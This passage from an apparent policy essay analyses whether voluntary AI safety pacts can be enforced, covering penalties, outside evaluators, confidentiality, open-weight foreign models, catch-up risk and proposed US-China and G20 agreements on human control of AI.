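A pact changes a company's incentives only if the company expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Suppose a developer could make $3 billion by secretly training a model during an agreed delay, and had a 50% chance of being caught. Only a penalty above $6 billion would deter it on financial grounds alone. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny by comparison, though a company that was caught would also lose trust and might lose its partners' cooperation.

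Much of what a pact would restrict happens inside the companies, where rivals cannot see it. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Parekh compares them to bank examiners, who work on site and check whether a bank's practices match its description of them. But unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiners away, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement or limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR.

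Confidentiality is a problem because the evidence that proves a company is keeping to a pact may also help its competitors. A government agency could receive the details from every company and publish only whether each had complied. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only once it has evidence about them, which an agency with staff inside each company could also supply.

### Foreign developers and open weights

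American and European rules do little about models that people can download. American companies already use Chinese open models widely, and an attacker can use them without dealing with any company. For these users, stricter rules on closed models leave b unchanged and may raise s.

The chairmen of two House committees have recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban could return some customers to American developers and so reduce the commercial cost of their safeguards. It would do much less to reduce misuse, because criminals could still use the models elsewhere and the business use it would restrict does little harm anyway. The ban is therefore easier to justify as a way to protect government systems from interference than as a way to reduce displacement.

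The fear that AI development will move abroad covers two risks. Developers could relocate to escape a law, but they would gain little if the law applies to everyone who sells in the market, as the EU's does. A leading laboratory would also have to find enough chips, electricity and skilled staff elsewhere. The more serious risk is that developers already abroad catch up. Suppose an American company takes six months to develop each generation of models, and a compulsory wait adds three months to each. A foreign rival that starts one generation behind and keeps to six months would draw level after 18 months.

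This example probably exaggerates the effect, because the American company could do other useful work while it waited. Foreign developers that learn from American models through distillation would also have less to copy if those models came out later. But Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to combine a slowdown with continued restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, so that the United States has a lead it can use for safety work. He also rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

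An agreement between the United States and China could make waiting less risky. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The hotline may help contain an accident, but it does not require developers to adopt better safeguards or to wait.

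Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to accept that humans must always control AI, and VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed this. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact would do most to reduce displacement if it also set conditions for publishing model weights. Otherwise, companies in one country that stayed out, or that allowed them to publish dangerous models, could supply users in all the others.
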